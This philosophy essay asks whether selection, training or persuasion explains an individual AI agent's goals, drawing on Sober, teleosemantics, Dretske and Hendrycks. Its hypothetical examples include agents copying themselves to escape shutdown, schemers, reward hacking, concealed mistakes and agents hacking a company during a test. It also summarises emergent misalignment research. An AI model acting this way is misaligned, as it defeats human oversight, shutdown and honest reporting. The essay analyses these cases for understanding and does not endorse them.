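### The heart that pumps and thumps

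Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober reads them as claiming that there can never be selection for one of two perfectly correlated traits and not for the other. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If every animal in a population has a heart that does both or neither, the animals whose hearts pump are the same ones whose hearts thump, so both traits go with leaving more offspring. Most biologists would say that there was selection for pumping and only selection of thumping, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought no such claim could be true.

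They argued that if there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, pumping would have spread without thumping had the two occurred separately. They thought this could be true only if a mind did the selecting with pumping in view, or if there was a law about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and they denied that there are any such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends on so much else.

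Sober agrees that selection is mindless but rejects the point about laws. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the mass of everything around it, yet there are laws of gravity. Biology has general models too. In one by Ronald Fisher, selection favours producing daughters when a population has more males than females and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

His main reply is that selection for a trait is a matter of what causes what. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that science can separate causes from correlations in other cases. Someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can drink scotch without ice, and then iced water, to find out which was responsible. Biologists can do the same with hearts by asking how well an animal would survive if its heart pumped silently or thumped without pumping. They can also disable one of two genes that always occur together, then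 the other, then both. These tests reveal a causal difference that already existed.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest grains and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober had stipulated that the aim of his toy was for balls to reach the bottom. Whatever the user wants, the sieve sorts by size, not colour. In nature, nobody has to stipulate the aim, because success means surviving and reproducing.

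Fodor later denied that the book made the claim about correlated traits, and said its thesis was that there can be no theory of "selection for". David Papineau pointed out in his review for Prospect that if the stronger claim were true, it would be wrong to say that we have eyes because they help us to see.

Sober has the much stronger argument in this exchange, but his reply doesn't help with the three agents. Suppose the fine-tuning that made some agents copy-seeking also gave them a formal writing style. An engineer could remove the style, then the goal, and find out which had made these agents multiply. Before the company offered its contract, there was no similar fact to discover about wanting copies, wanting money and staying available, because all three goals had produced the same number of copies.

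### When history is part of what a goal is

The discussion so far has treated an agent's history as separate from its goal. Some philosophers think history is part of what makes a mental state the state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys their theories of what makes a thought or desire about one thing rather than another, which are often called teleosemantics.

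Neander defined an organ's function as the effect for which selection favoured organs of that type in an animal's ancestors. A heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to thump, even if the heart is too damaged to pump. This definition depends on Sober's distinction between selection for a property and selection of the things that have it. Without that distinction, thumping would also count as a function, because the hearts that selection favoured for pumping also thumped.

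Ruth Millikan and Neander both extend this idea to the brain, but they disagree about what its signals represent. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, a signal in its brain makes its tongue shoot out. Millikan holds that the signal represents frog food, because shooting out the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Neander thinks the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye responds to those features and cannot detect nutrition.

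In Papineau's version, which deals directly with desires, a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it. The money-seeking agents' desire led them to do paid work, and the money paid for servers that let them make copies. If selection favoured the desire because of the copies, it may really be a desire for copies rather than money.

Papineau saw the same difficulty in the desire for food, which also leads to digestion and eventually to offspring. He answered in 1998 that a desire is for its most immediate effect, when the desire is treated as a single part of the system and not analysed further. On this view, the money-seekers' desire is for money. Critics doubt that this fully removes the difficulty.

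Paul Pietroski raised a related objection to Millikan's theory using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets the kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu's brain means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would happily run to it. Like the server company's contract, the flag separates what an agent pursues from what that pursuit used to bring about.

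If one of these theories is right, selection helps constitute an agent's goal, which is different from causing it. A genuine banknote may have the same paper and ink as a perfect forgery. It is genuine because the central bank issued it, which no test of the paper would reveal. Similarly, two agents could run on the same weights and instructions and behave identically, but want different things because different effects had helped their ancestors.

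This seems to give the Positive View an example that meets even Sober's test. Suppose a shutdown notice puts agent 3 into an inner state that makes it both move its files to another server and ask its customers for help. In one history, moving the files saved its ancestors. In another, the move always came too late, but the customers complained and the company backed down. Agent 3 survives in both histories and starts agent 4 with the same weights and instructions. On Papineau's theory, the inner state in agent 4 is for escaping in the first history and for getting help in the second. So the same agent, with the same maker, would have had a different desire if selection had favoured something else.

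Sober could accept this without giving up much. By his definition, a trait is an adaptation for some task only if it evolved because it was selected for doing that task. Selection therefore helps explain why a particular thumb counts as an adaptation, but not why its owner has a thumb. He could treat agent 4's desire the same way, since agent 4 would do the same two things in response to a shutdown notice in either history. Agent 4's goals, in the sense defined at the start, are the same in both.

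### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is the best-known objection to these theories. Particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so on the standard versions of these theories he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this hard to accept.

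One defender, Neander, argued that anything in nature as intricate as an eye comes from some process of design, counting natural selection as one, so we attribute functions to Swampman's eyes out of habit. She and Millikan also compared desire to water. Before anyone knew water's chemistry, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, even though such water is impossible. A Swampman with desires may likewise be impossible, even if we think we can imagine one. Papineau replies that his theory is about what desires are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature cannot refute it.

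Papineau's reply would be harder to defend if there were real cases like Swampman, and copied agents could supply some. Suppose a garbled line in one agent's memory makes it start copying itself. Six months later it has thousands of descendants, and one of them has exactly the same weights, instructions and memory as the first agent had when it started copying. Selection has favoured the garbled line for six months, so in the descendant the line has the function of making copies. In the first agent it had no such history, so on a strict version of the theory it had no function. Yet the two agents would behave identically, and it seems odd to say that only one wants copies.

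Millikan has an answer that would cover many such cases. An octopus may display a pattern that no octopus has displayed before, but the pattern is still for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it is for camouflage. She uses the same idea to explain how people can have thoughts about new things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of iPads, which we care about although they played no part in our evolution. If training made the agent good at acting on text in its memory, even a garbled line might get its purpose from that ability. But that purpose would come entirely from training, not from selection among copies.

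### Training as the relevant history

Philosophers who apply these theories to language models have mostly asked whether training is the right kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with natural selection and finds one crucial difference, that training is not a blind search. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is unclear whether models go through the relevant kind of selection, but adds that learning may be enough on its own, as Dretske and others have held for animals.

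*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) predicts that any theory based only on evolution will be hard to apply to language models, and uses Nicholas Shea's looser theory instead. For Shea, a system's outputs can get their function from natural selection, learning, a designer, or having helped that same system survive. A rogue agent that had stayed running for a year by paying its own bills could therefore have a state that was for paying bills, even if it had no ancestors and no rivals. A theory that accepts more kinds of history relies less on selection among copies to explain what one agent's states are for.

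*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's account of language, according to which a word or grammatical form gets its function from the history of its use, not from what it does on one occasion. The function of an imperative is to get the hearer to comply. On this account, the old instruction to stay available still has the function of keeping the agent available, even if its main effect for years has been to fill servers with copies.

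However, a history of being copied may not be enough to make a state represent something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only in a system already organised to use that state, and does not explain how such a system arises. A garbled line that the agent never read would not be about anything, no matter how many times the agent copied it.

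Other accounts of desire don't require a history. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many of them allow AI agents built on language models to have beliefs and desires, including one on which having a desire is just being disposed to think and behave in certain ways. On that account, Swampman has Davidson's desires, and the first agent with the garbled line wants copies as much as its descendants do. The server company would also do better to use that account to draft its contract, because an agent that wants money will take the pay and stop copying, whatever purpose its desire served in its ancestors.

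## Agents whose goals change while they exist: training and influence from other agents

In most of the examples so far, an agent's goal was fixed from the moment it started. Real agents' goals can change, because developers retrain models and a running agent may take up a new goal because of something it reads. Whatever causes such a change helps explain why that individual agent has its current goal.

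Suppose two laboratories each want a model that accepts shutdown. The first trains 100 models on slightly different data, gives them all the same test and keeps the only one that passes. The second trains a single model, tests it every evening and trains it further after each failure. The model first passes on the 38th evening.

Both laboratories now have a model that accepts shutdown, but the test helps explain that trait only in the second laboratory's model. Training data had already made the first laboratory's model accept shutdown before the test. If that laboratory had wanted a model that refuses shutdown, it would have kept one of the other 99 models. The second laboratory would have kept training the same model until it refused. Sober asks whether different selection would have given the same individual a different trait, and the second laboratory's method meets that kind of criterion.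 "The same model" here means the one that engineers follow through training, even though its weights change every day.

Training is usually over before an instance starts. An agent that starts today may receive weights that have not changed for months, much as an animal receives its genes. Training then explains the agent's goal as something the agent inherited. This is still a developmental explanation, and it doesn't depend on whether any other agent survived.

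### How a reward changes one model

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which the laboratory gives a model a task, lets it produce several responses and scores each one. The score is called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the high-scoring responses more likely. The laboratory repeats this many times.

A small example shows how closely this can resemble selection. Suppose a model can respond to a shutdown notice either by starting a copy or by stopping. Let *p* be the probability that it starts a copy, and let the two responses earn rewards of $r_C$ and $r_S$. In one idealised version of the algorithm, each round of training changes the odds of copying as follows:

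$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\eta(r_C - r_S)}$$

The number η (eta) is the algorithm's step size. If the reward is 1 for copying and 0 for stopping, and η is 0.182, each round multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2. A model that copies itself in 1 per cent of cases at the start does so in about 28 per cent after 20 rounds and 94 per cent after 40.

The same equation produced the same figures for the million agents that copied themselves. But the 94 per cent there was a share of a population in which no agent had changed, whereas here it is the probability that one model will respond in a certain way, up from 1 per cent before training. The algorithm changes the model by sorting its responses. The model then produces each new response from its altered weights, not by copying earlier responses.

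Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini drew a similar parallel in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They thought B. F. Skinner's theory of how rewards change one creature's behaviour had much the same form as Darwin's theory of how selection changes a population. They asked why everybody still believes Darwin when almost nobody still believes Skinner. The argument is weak because two theories can have the same form but very different evidence. Whether or not Skinner was right about animals, engineers design reinforcement learning so that rewarded responses become more likely.

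If *p* is exactly zero in the formula, the odds stay at zero whatever the reward, because the model never produces the response that would earn it. But in real networks, the same weights contribute to many responses, so strengthening one response can change others that nobody rewarded.

### A cat that learned the sound of her food

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a brain state can be about something. He held that learning, unlike natural selection, can explain why an individual is wired as it is. He set out his account of learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Richardson illustrates this account with his cat, Zoey, in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996).

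Zoey has an internal state that reliably occurs when someone pours food into her dish. Dretske calls such a state an indicator, like a petrol gauge. As a kitten, Zoey sometimes happened to investigate the dish after hearing the sound of pouring, and found food there. These rewards caused the state to control her behaviour, so she now comes running whenever she hears the sound. The state has also acquired the function of indicating that food is being poured. If the sound of marbles triggers it, it misrepresents what is happening, which an indicator without a function could not do.

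If Zoey's food had always followed a bell, the same cat would now run to the bell, so her own past explains the connection between the sound and her running. An inherited reflex is different. Suppose a kitten freezes at a hiss because its ancestors survived by doing so. Its genes and growth connect the hiss to the freezing, and it would freeze even if everything that hissed had become harmless before it was born. Selection explains why such kittens are common. Buller cites Dretske when he denies that selection is even a distant cause of what an individual does.

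In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske also distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, which people easily confuse. In his example, the movement of a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they make the cursor move when the mouse does. For a rogue agent, a shutdown notice might be the triggering cause of a new copy, and the structuring cause would be whatever training made shutdown notices lead to copying. An engineer who asks why the agent copied itself at three o'clock may only want to know about the notice, but if she asks why a notice makes it copy itself rather than stop, she wants the structuring cause.

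Buller makes a related point about gazelles, which inherit a disposition to stot, or leap stiffly into the air, when they see a predator. A gazelle that never sees a predator still has this disposition, though it never stots. Likewise, an agent that has never received a shutdown notice may already be disposed to copy itself if it receives one.

Dretske seemed to give natural selection a larger role in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), where he argued that selection can make a state conscious by favouring it for the information it carries. He compared this to a variable resistor, an electrical part that becomes a volume control when someone chooses it for that purpose and installs it in an amplifier. Macpherson (2002), in *The Power of Natural Selection*, replies that installing the resistor lets it do something it could not do on the shelf. Natural selection can only favour a state that is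 already connected to behaviour in a useful way, so it makes such states more common without giving them new effects.

Dretske also noticed that someone can choose a part to be a volume control and wire it in even though it doesn't work. Macpherson answers that this person at least intends the part to have a new effect, whereas natural selection involves no intentions.

Her paper is about consciousness, but her distinction also separates training from selection among agents. Training can do what the person with the amplifier does. A model may already have an internal state that registers shutdown notices but has no influence on copying. Reinforcement learning can then give that state an influence on copying, whereas shutting down 989,000 other agents does not create that connection in the agents that remain.

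### Six thousand examples of unsafe code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues showed how far training can change a model beyond the task it was trained on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to imitate these responses instead of earning rewards for its own.

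The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some recommended that AIs enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers to the same questions.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the users in the examples had openly asked for, for instance to teach a class on computer security. So the effect apparently depended on training examples in which the model wrote insecure code with no sign that the user wanted it.

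This is good evidence about what causes one model's behaviour. Each version began with the same weights, and the data the researchers gave it explains why it answered one way rather than another. The researchers got this result without breeding or discarding models.

The experiment is weaker evidence about goals. A model that gives a misaligned answer about one time in five may not be pursuing any goal. The researchers also chose the eight questions, so the 20 per cent figure does not mean that a fifth of everything the model wrote was hostile. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change the goals a model appears to have. To show that fine-tuning had given the model a new goal, the researchers would have needed to see the model pursue one and change its methods when its first attempt failed.

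### Sorting inside one model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model is an attempt to predict what training will make an AI want. Using it involves drawing a graph of the possible consequences of the AI's actions in training, such as earning a reward or having influence after deployment, and then asking which patterns of computation inside the AI would lead to actions that help those patterns gain influence in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* hypothesizes that these patterns are the most likely to end up with that influence.

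The three kinds of motivation described earlier all do well on this test. In the follow-up, a schemer is an AI that behaves well in training for the sake of a long-term goal, and a kludge is an AI with a mix of narrower aims. A kludge might have habits of flattering the user and writing code that passes only the tests it expects.

When the behavioral selection model is applied to the training of one AI, it describes sorting among the patterns within the AI and change in the AI itself. Suppose two patterns compete to handle programming tasks. One leads the AI to try to solve the problem, and the other leads it to look for a way to pass the tests without solving it. At first, the second pattern handles 5 per cent of the tasks. It earns more reward, so training increases its influence until it handles 90 per cent. The patterns have been sorted, as the children were, and each may be much the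 same as before. But the AI has changed from one that mostly solves problems into one that mostly cheats.

A defender of the Negative View could make the same argument about patterns within an agent: if training only gave the cheating pattern more influence, it doesn't explain why that pattern cheats. This seems right for a pattern that existed before training and stayed the same. But by adjusting weights, training can also alter a pattern, combine it with another or create a new one, and then training would be part of that pattern's history.

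Developers can also select among whole AIs, as the first laboratory does. If a company trains ten models and deploys the one that performs best, its choice explains which motivations reach the public, but not why the chosen model has them. A schemer could gain from behaving well in either laboratory. The first would choose it over other models, and the second might spare it the training that would have replaced its goal.

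According to the follow-up, AIs' motivations will probably keep changing after deployment, as human motivations change through culture. Culture, it says, explains a huge part of what people want that selection for behaviour in our ancestors' environment does not. It also says that AIs currently tend to become incoherent over very long stretches of text, and that their errors accumulate instead of being corrected. Cultural processes are likely to matter more, on this account, as AIs communicate better with other instances, remember more, keep learning while in use and gain control over how they learn.

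If that is right, an account of a rogue agent's goals that ends with its training could be out of date, because the agent may have got its present goal from another agent it met recently.

### From 1 per cent to 65 per cent without selection

Such changes can make a rare goal common even when no goal leads to more copies than any other. Suppose again that there are a million agents, 1 per cent of them copy-seeking. This time the task-bound agents copy themselves just as often, perhaps because their tasks call for it, and all agents are equally likely to survive. In each round, an operator retrains 5 per cent of the remaining task-bound agents, chosen at random, which makes them copy-seeking. No copy-seeker changes back.

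Each round leaves 95 per cent of the task-bound share, so after *n* rounds the copy-seekers' share is:

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.95^{n}$$

After 20 rounds, this is about 65 per cent. There has been no selection for or against copy-seeking, so the whole change is in the Price equation's transmission term.

If the equal rate of copying is zero, the same million agents exist throughout. After 20 rounds, about 645,000 of them are copy-seeking, of which 635,000 were once task-bound. We could explain why one of these 635,000 has its goal by saying that the operator retrained it in round 12. If the rate were above zero, some copy-seekers would have received the goal from a maker that the operator had retrained.

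Agents might also change one another's goals. Suppose that in each round every task-bound agent hears from one other agent, chosen at random. If that agent is copy-seeking, the listener has a one-in-five chance of becoming copy-seeking too. Task-bound agents therefore hear from copy-seekers more often as copy-seekers become more common. The table compares the results with the earlier population, in which copy-seekers grew by 20 per cent a round and no agent changed its goal.

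| What happens in each round | Share after 1 round | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-seekers make more copies | 1.2% | 28% | 94% |
| An operator retrains 5% of task-bound agents | 6% | 65% | 87% |
| Copy-seekers persuade agents that hear from them | 1.2% | 29% | 96% |

The operator's retraining works fastest at the start, when there are many task-bound agents to retrain. Persuasion is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. Selection followed almost exactly the same course, but it worked by copy-seekers making more copies and replacing the other agents, whereas persuasion changes the goals of agents that already exist.

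### A trait that needs the right neighbours

Persuasion and selection can also work together. Selection may make copy-seekers common, and their prevalence may then lead an agent that didn't start out seeking copies to adopt that goal. Lewens described a case with this structure in his 2001 reply to Matthen. Suppose a trait develops normally in an individual only if a certain proportion of the surrounding members of its species have that trait or some other trait, and selection maintains that proportion. Different selection would change the proportion and so disrupt the trait's development in that individual.

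For example, chicks of an imaginary songbird species learn a complex song if most of the adults nearby sing it, and a simple one otherwise. If selection keeps complex singers in the majority, it seems to help explain why a particular chick grew up to sing the complex song. The same chick could have hatched from the same egg if selection had favoured simple singers in the rest of the wood.

In an AI version, a customer starts a new, unrelated agent in round 40 of the population in which copy-seekers make more copies. The agent begins as task-bound, but its instructions are to learn from more experienced agents. It reads posts by ten agents picked at random, and takes up copy-seeking if at least six of them are copy-seekers. By then 94 per cent of the population are copy-seekers, so the chance that it becomes one is over 99.9 per cent. In round 20, the chance would have been about 3 per cent.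 If selection had never favoured copy-seekers, their share would still be 1 per cent, and the chance would be about one in five billion.

The customer would have started this agent regardless of what happened to the other agents, so we don't need to decide whether an agent with a different maker could have been the same agent. Selection among the other agents changed the new agent's goal by changing what it read.

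Lewens did not think his case threatened the Negative View. He said that its defenders had argued only about an individual's genotype (its genes), whereas his case concerns its phenotype (the traits it develops). McLoone replied in 2013 that he could find no evidence of this restriction in their writing. Most of them write about traits in general. McLoone therefore concluded that the traditional Negative View was wrong, because it ignored how phenotypes respond to a social environment. Cheng reports that McLoone then defended a narrower version, that selection cannot explain why an individual has one variant of a gene rather than another.

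Witteveen agrees with McLoone about what earlier defenders meant but thinks the traditional view needs no revision. He calls explanations like Lewens's "selection-on-development" explanations and counts them as developmental. The state of a population can affect how an individual develops, he says, but development still explains the individual's traits. Selection explains why one trait rather than another spread between generations.

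This reply is less convincing than his reply to Birch. Witteveen accepts that the proportion of neighbours with a trait can help explain an individual's trait, and everyone accepts that selection can explain the proportion. A cause of a cause doesn't always belong in the explanation, as the argument about the appendix and the thumb showed. But here it does, because different selection would have produced a different proportion, and the same agent would then have ended up with a different goal. If every influence that reaches an individual counts as development and therefore not as selection, the Negative View is true only because of how its defenders define "development" and "selection".

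If selection made copy-seekers common, it is relevant even though other causes could have done the same. Witteveen could correctly point out that the ten posts would have had the same effect if the operator's retraining had made copy-seekers common instead. But a drought that ruins a harvest helps explain why a village is hungry, even though locusts could also have ruined the harvest.

Lewens's case also causes trouble for Buller's account of how selection works. Buller divides evolution into a process that produces variation, through reproduction and development, and a process of selection that winnows it. Selection changes how common each gene is, and so which kinds of development will be common in the next generation, but on his account it produces no trait in any individual. This division works well when an individual's development doesn't depend on how common a trait is. In Lewens's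 case it does, so the result of selection affects how individuals develop.

### A host, a bacterium and a mouse with only daughters

Cheng rejects the Negative View because of three counterexamples of his own, all of which take the individual's existence for granted.

His first example involves symbiosis, in which different species live closely together. During its life, an animal picks up one of two types of microbe. The first type gives the animal trait P1, and the second gives it trait P2. Because the first type has outcompeted the second, the animal picks up the first and has P1. If selection among the microbes had favoured the second type, the same animal would probably have had P2.

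Defenders of the Negative View could treat the microbe as part of the animal's environment, as they treat Lewens's neighbours, and defend only the narrower claim about genes. Cheng's second case is meant to rule out this reply. Bacteria can pass genes to bacteria that are not their offspring. Suppose a bacterium receives a gene this way from another kind of bacterium, in which selection has preserved the gene for many generations. If selection had eliminated the gene, the recipient would still exist but would lack it.

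An anonymous reviewer had already raised a case like this with McLoone, who replied that, given origin essentialism, the recipient would not have been the same bacterium without the gene, and that such transfers are special cases. Cheng answers that the gene is a small and marginal part of the recipient's genome, and that we don't call a virus a bacterium's parent when it transfers genes to it. He adds that gene transfer is common among microbes.

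A simpler answer to McLoone's first reply is that the bacterium existed before it received the gene. A history in which it receives the gene and one in which it doesn't can therefore share its whole earlier life, just as Helgeson's two histories of his journey to work share his life up to that morning. This answer doesn't depend on who the bacterium's parents could have been.

The third case is Cheng's fictional male mouse, which has many offspring, all daughters. A gene on his X chromosome produces a molecule that prevents sperm without the gene from developing properly. His Y chromosome lacks the gene, so his Y-carrying sperm don't mature and he has no sons. Biologists have observed similar effects in fruit flies and usually regard them as selection at the level of genes. Cheng argues that this selection helps explain a trait of the whole mouse.

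This seems the weakest of the three. The mouse's trait is a frequency, the share of daughters among his offspring, and Sober never denied that selection explains frequencies. Similarly, a school that has only good readers has that feature only because of who is in it.

A careful defender of the Negative View could also accept all three of Cheng's cases as they stand and say that none concerns an individual in the population where selection took place. Witteveen words the view as a claim about selection in a population and the individuals born in that same population. Cheng's animal is not one of the microbes, his recipient is a different kind of bacterium from the donor, and his mouse is not a gene.

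But that defence doesn't cover every case, because bacteria also pass genes to members of their own kind. Selection might preserve a gene in most of a population, and a bacterium born without it might then receive it from a neighbour. Selection in that population would help explain why that bacterium has the gene rather than lacking it. Lewens's case also involves only one population. So the Negative View seems false if it is the claim that selection never explains why an individual has its traits. Cheng still thinks the view holds in many cases and draws attention to a real difference between explanations by selection and by development.

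All three of his cases have counterparts among AI agents. The microbe's counterpart could be a bookkeeping tool that comes in two versions, one of which includes an instruction to make spare copies of the agent using it. That version spreads faster because every spare copy also loads it. An agent that needs to do bookkeeping will probably load this version, and may become copy-seeking as a result.

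An AI counterpart to the bacterium would be an agent that exchanges adapters with other agents. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that alter how a model behaves. An agent that installs another agent's adapter changes itself, not just its surroundings, so restricting the Negative View to weights instead of traits wouldn't save it here, just as restricting it to genes doesn't save it for bacteria. Cheng's point that the new material is marginal might not carry over, though, because an adapter can change a model's goal even when it is tiny compared with the model. It would be safer to rely on the agent's continuous existence before and after the installation.

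Natural selection among the notes in an agent's memory can give that agent a new goal. Suppose an agent copies the notes it considers important into a new file every night and deletes the old file. One note reads, "Always keep a spare copy of yourself running. Important: keep this note." Notes about finished jobs soon disappear, but this one survives, and the agent sometimes copies it into several places. After three months, such notes make up much of the agent's memory, and it looks for a new server whenever one of its running copies stops. This is natural selection because the notes differ, the differences are passed on, and the wording of some notes gets them copied more often.

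The agent reads its notes and acts on them, so a change in how common they are can change what it does next. This goal is therefore more than a frequency, unlike the mouse's share of daughters.

### If 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack

Suppose 1,200 agents take a test of their hacking skills. They are supposed to work alone but find a way to exchange messages on a shared board. A few of them break into an outside company's computers to find out how the test scores them, and by the end 700 agents have joined the attack.

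About 58 per cent of the agents (700 of 1,200) joined the attack. Selection could have produced that share if agents inclined to attack had made more copies of themselves than the others. But these figures are not evidence of that, because they count the agents that joined, and an agent can join without having any descendants. Influence through the message board is a more natural explanation, in which case the share grew mostly as existing agents changed what they were doing.

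If the agents ran on the same or similar weights and faced the same test, however, many of them might have decided to attack without reading any messages from other agents. Their shared training would then explain most of the 58 per cent, and the board may have mainly helped them coordinate. The 700 agents may also have had no new goal. An agent that had wanted a high score from the start could have joined because the attack looked like a way to get one.

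Records of when each agent read and wrote its messages would help to separate these explanations. If agents tended to join the attack soon after reading another agent's plan, and those that had not read it tended to stay out, that would suggest influence. If agents joined at much the same rate whether or not they had read anything, shared training would be more likely. The records would support a role for reproduction only if they also showed that agents started copies during the test and that those that joined the attack started more copies than the rest.

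## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite Butler as a forerunner of a more rigorous argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, wrote when ChatGPT was a few months old, and mostly about AIs that did not yet exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

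1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will differ from one another, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others.
2. Competition will make natural selection a strong force in AI development. Companies and armed forces that let AIs make decisions will beat those that check every decision, so people will gradually lose control over which AIs survive.
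3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Animals often help relatives, or partners who repay them, but humans are not related to AIs and will eventually have little to offer them.
4. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. An agent of the second kind has more options because it can break the law when that would be an advantage. It will generally do better, so agents like it will spread.

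Later versions of the argument add some detail. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on the paper and describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. In his slides for the course *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) lists copying, modification and imitation as ways one AI's features can pass to another.

### A selfish translation program

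Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. By this definition, a popular translation program is selfish if it takes customers from human translators.

Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to establish but less informative about motives. Any agent that spreads widely must have features that help it spread, and we can ask whether its spread harms us without asking what its goals are. But Hendrycks also says that the most influential agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That may also be true of the translation program, which nobody expects to have hostile motives towards translators.

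His main claims fall into two groups. Some are about which agents become common or influential, and others are about what moves a single agent:

| Hendrycks's claim | What it is about | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off | Which agents become common | Differences in survival |
| Agents with looser rules will outperform agents with strict ones | Which agents become influential | Differences in results |
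| Agents that hide dangerous traits will become more common | Which agents become common | Overseers removing agents that don't hide them |
| Agents will protect themselves because they cannot achieve their goals once switched off | What moves one agent | The goals it already has |
| An agent with slight selfish tendencies may become more selfish as it gains power | What moves one agent | What it learns from its own successes |
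| Natural selection creates incentives for agents to act against human interests | What moves one agent | A further premise about training, inheritance or existing goals |

The Negative View is compatible with the first five claims. The first three are about frequencies and influence, and the fourth and fifth explain an agent's behaviour by its own goals and experience. Only the last claim moves from selection to an individual's motives.

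### The dog in the Seine and the lion's cubs

Two of Hendrycks's animal stories illustrate what is missing from that claim. In 1908, a dog in Paris pulled a drowning child out of the Seine, and people gave him a steak. He rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realised that he was pushing the children in. The steaks gave this dog an incentive because he experienced the reward and changed his behaviour.

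Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Lions that do this leave more offspring, so the disposition spreads. A gentle lion leaves fewer cubs, but he gets no reward, such as a steak, that could teach him to kill, and he never learns that killing would have brought him more cubs. Selection makes gentle lions rarer without giving any of them a reason to change.

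An agent can be in the gentle lion's position. Suppose a company shuts down every agent that reports its own mistakes. Soon most of the agents still running are ones that conceal their mistakes. Then a customer starts a new agent from an old file whose weights and instructions make it honest. The shutdowns have not changed this agent, and it has no information about them. It will report its first mistake, and the company will shut it down. Selection has favoured concealment, but this agent never had an incentive to conceal anything.

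To get from "selection favours concealment" to "this agent has an incentive to conceal", Hendrycks needs to explain how the agent came to be as it is. Training could have given it the incentive if the company, instead of shutting it down, lowered its reward after each report and adjusted its weights. The agent could also have inherited a motive if it was copied from an agent that wanted to hide its mistakes, and received whatever made that agent want this. The spread of the earlier agent's behaviour isn't enough to show this, because the same successful behaviour can come from different goals, as it did in the agents that copied themselves, some for money and others to stay available.

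An agent that already wants to keep running might also learn about the shutdowns. It would then have an incentive in the ordinary sense, but only because of a goal that the shutdowns did not give it. Boudry and Friederich treat this kind of reasoning as separate from natural selection. It is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all try to keep running.

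Hendrycks contrasts this with what he calls fitness convergence. He imagines AIs that can edit their own values. Some make it their main goal to spread, and these outcompete the rest until every influential AI cares about little else. This explains how such a goal could become common, but not why any AI would make the edit. An AI that wants to cure malaria would have a poor reason to make spreading its goal instead, because it would then stop trying to cure malaria. If it made the edit by mistake, the mistake would explain its new goal, and selection would explain why so many AIs later shared it.

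Competition can affect an individual agent's goals more directly, through the people who run it. Suppose 100 freight companies each use one agent. Ten have told their agent not to get caught breaking the law, and the other 90 have told theirs to obey it. The ten make more money, so each year a fifth of the companies that still tell their agent to obey the law switch to the looser instruction. After ten years, about 90 of the 100 agents have the looser instruction.

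The companies could have done this by deleting their old agents and installing copies of a rival's, in which case the looser agents spread by selection and no agent changed. Or each company could have kept its agent and rewritten the instructions. Then there was no selection among agents, and the whole change was in the Price equation's transmission term. In that second case, competition does explain why a particular agent is willing to break the law, because its company saw what rivals were earning and changed its instructions.

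Hendrycks counts both as retention because he requires only that later agents resemble earlier ones in some way. This lets him apply evolutionary reasoning to almost any technology, but it hides the difference between the two routes that matters for individual agents. The second route explains an agent's goals most directly, and it isn't natural selection among agents.

### Breeding AIs like dogs

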